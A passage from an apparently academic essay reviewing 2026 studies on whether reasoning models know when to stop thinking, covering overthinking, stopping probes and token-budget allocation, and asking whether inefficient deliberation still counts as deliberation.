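Comparing one model's repeated attempts at the same problem would give better evidence. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a result of this kind by Shrivastava and colleagues on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. In 72 per cent of the problems that drew both right and wrong answers, the longer response was more likely to be wrong. The competition has only 30 problems, but the result agrees with Wang's.

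A system that spends longer on its failures than on its successes does not necessarily allocate effort badly. Suppose a solver tries one method after another, each with a 30 per cent chance of working, and gives up after ten. Its successes take about three tries on average and its failures always take ten, even though every try had the same chance of success and may have been worth making. Wang makes the related point that a decision-maker must judge the value of continuing before knowing the outcome.

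To measure that value directly, Wang proposes randomly assigning different token budgets to runs of the same model on the same problem. If accuracy rises with the budget, the extra thinking is useful on average, even if many of the longest runs fail.

### Do models know when to stop?

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, point out that predicting whether a run will end in a correct answer is not enough to decide whether it should continue. Suppose two runs each have a 50 per cent chance of ending correctly if they continue. If stopped now, the first would be right 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent, so stopping would improve the first run's chance of being correct and reduce the second's. Researchers therefore have to compare the current answer with the one that continuing would give.

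They made this comparison at 379 points where a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 already had the right answer to a mathematics problem. When the model continued four times from each point, its accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. It kept the right answer all four times at 348 of the points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

In another test, the researchers inserted a false correction into 90 traces that had reached the right answer. When the model was forced to answer immediately afterwards, it was right only 32 per cent of the time, but when it could keep reasoning, it was right 94 per cent of the time. The false correction changed the answer the model would have given, and further reasoning usually restored the right one. This is some of the best evidence that a trace can contain real reconsideration.

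*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports much worse results. After its models first reached a correct answer, the probability that they still had it fell to about 20 per cent over the next hundred or so steps. Two kinds of selection may exaggerate this decline. The first correct answer may be a lucky guess, and runs that last another hundred steps tend to be on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues found the second effect in their own data. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the small model's unfinished runs fell by 8.3 points because runs on easier problems finished and left the group. The runs still going at 4,096 tokens had improved by 8.5 points over the same interval.

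In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) forced six models to answer 16 times at each of many points along their reasoning traces. On average, 64.3 per cent of the tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9.03 percentage points below the peak.

Some of this drop is probably chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50 per cent throughout a trace and researchers test it at 30 points with 16 answers each. The best of the 30 results will be about 75 per cent on average, so accuracy will seem to fall by 25 points although nothing has changed. Zhou and colleagues estimated that even a perfect stopping rule, with access to the right answers, would raise the accuracy of their two main models by only about two points, though it would save 39 per cent of the tokens.

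The better-supported criticism is that models write a lot after their answers have stopped changing. Guan and colleagues found that most late steps had no measurable effect on accuracy. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models produced 41 to 52 per cent of their tokens after first reaching their final answer. But a check that confirms an answer may still have been worth making. Similarly, chess players were sensible to think longer in uncertain positions, even when their first choice turned out to be best.

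Some evidence suggests that models contain information about when to stop. In *ROM* (2026), a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations distinguished the last tokens of the first correct solution from the tokens that followed. The probe was still 85 per cent accurate after the researchers removed what the wording alone could predict. As with any probe, this does not show that the model uses the information.

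Huang and colleagues conclude that models implicitly know when to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides this. They explored several continuations at once and kept those to which the model gave the highest average probability. On 100 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 84 to 92 per cent, while responses shortened from about 3,400 to 2,600 tokens. When the token that ends the trace appeared on these paths, it tended to be the model's most probable next token. This shows that the model assigns high probability to some short, accurate traces. It is weaker evidence that the model can judge the value of continuing while it writes a single trace, because the search supplied comparisons that the model does not normally make.

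### Sharing a budget between questions

In all these tests, it is unclear what a model loses by thinking longer. If extra tokens carry no penalty, a model has no reason to save them, however little they help. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made the tradeoff explicit by giving seven models, including two versions of DeepSeek-V4, exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with a single token budget for the whole exam. The models could see how many points each question was worth and answer in any order.

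The models mostly worked through the questions in order and used fewer tokens on later ones. The correlation between a question's position and the number of tokens used on it was −0.34 on average, and −0.48 in the longest exams. The number of points a question was worth made little difference, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.11. In one set of ten-question exams, 32 per cent of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even when it answered each one alone and could use up to 40,960 tokens.

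The two DeepSeek-V4 models tended to start with the hardest questions when these came first, even though they were worth the fewest points. They scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower in this order than when the easy, valuable questions came first. When told to plan their time, models spread their tokens over more questions but did not direct them towards the valuable ones. On 20-question exams, every model did worse than when it answered each question separately with an equal share of the budget.

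A model that loses track of how many tokens it has used might run out before the end, but this would not explain why it ignores the points. These models clearly fail on the fourth mark when they have to choose between questions. Fan and colleagues did not test the strongest closed models, which may do better.

### Is inefficient deliberation still deliberation?

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that language models don't think, because a thinker must be mostly rational and language models are not. Gottlieb and colleagues answer that a bad inference is still an inference, just as seeing a straight stick as bent is still seeing. The same reply works for deliberation, since a person who spends a week choosing between two nearly identical kettles is still deliberating, even if the choice doesn't merit that much time.

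Passing on the fourth mark should therefore count more in favour of deliberation than failing counts against it. Nothing about an accumulator with a fixed boundary would make it respond to the value of further thought, and the same is true of a model that has learned to write long traces for problems that look hard. A system that does respond is probably doing more than either. But a system that fails may still weigh considerations and let them determine its choice.

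Wasted effort counts against deliberation if the extra text could not have changed the answer. Researchers can test this by inserting a new, decisive consideration at different points in a trace. If a consideration inserted near the end still changes the answer, the model was still open to reasons and was just slow to finish. If insertions stop changing the answer halfway through, only the first half can have been deliberation. By this standard, the models in the exam study may well deliberate about each question, even though they show little sign of deliberating about which questions deserve the effort.
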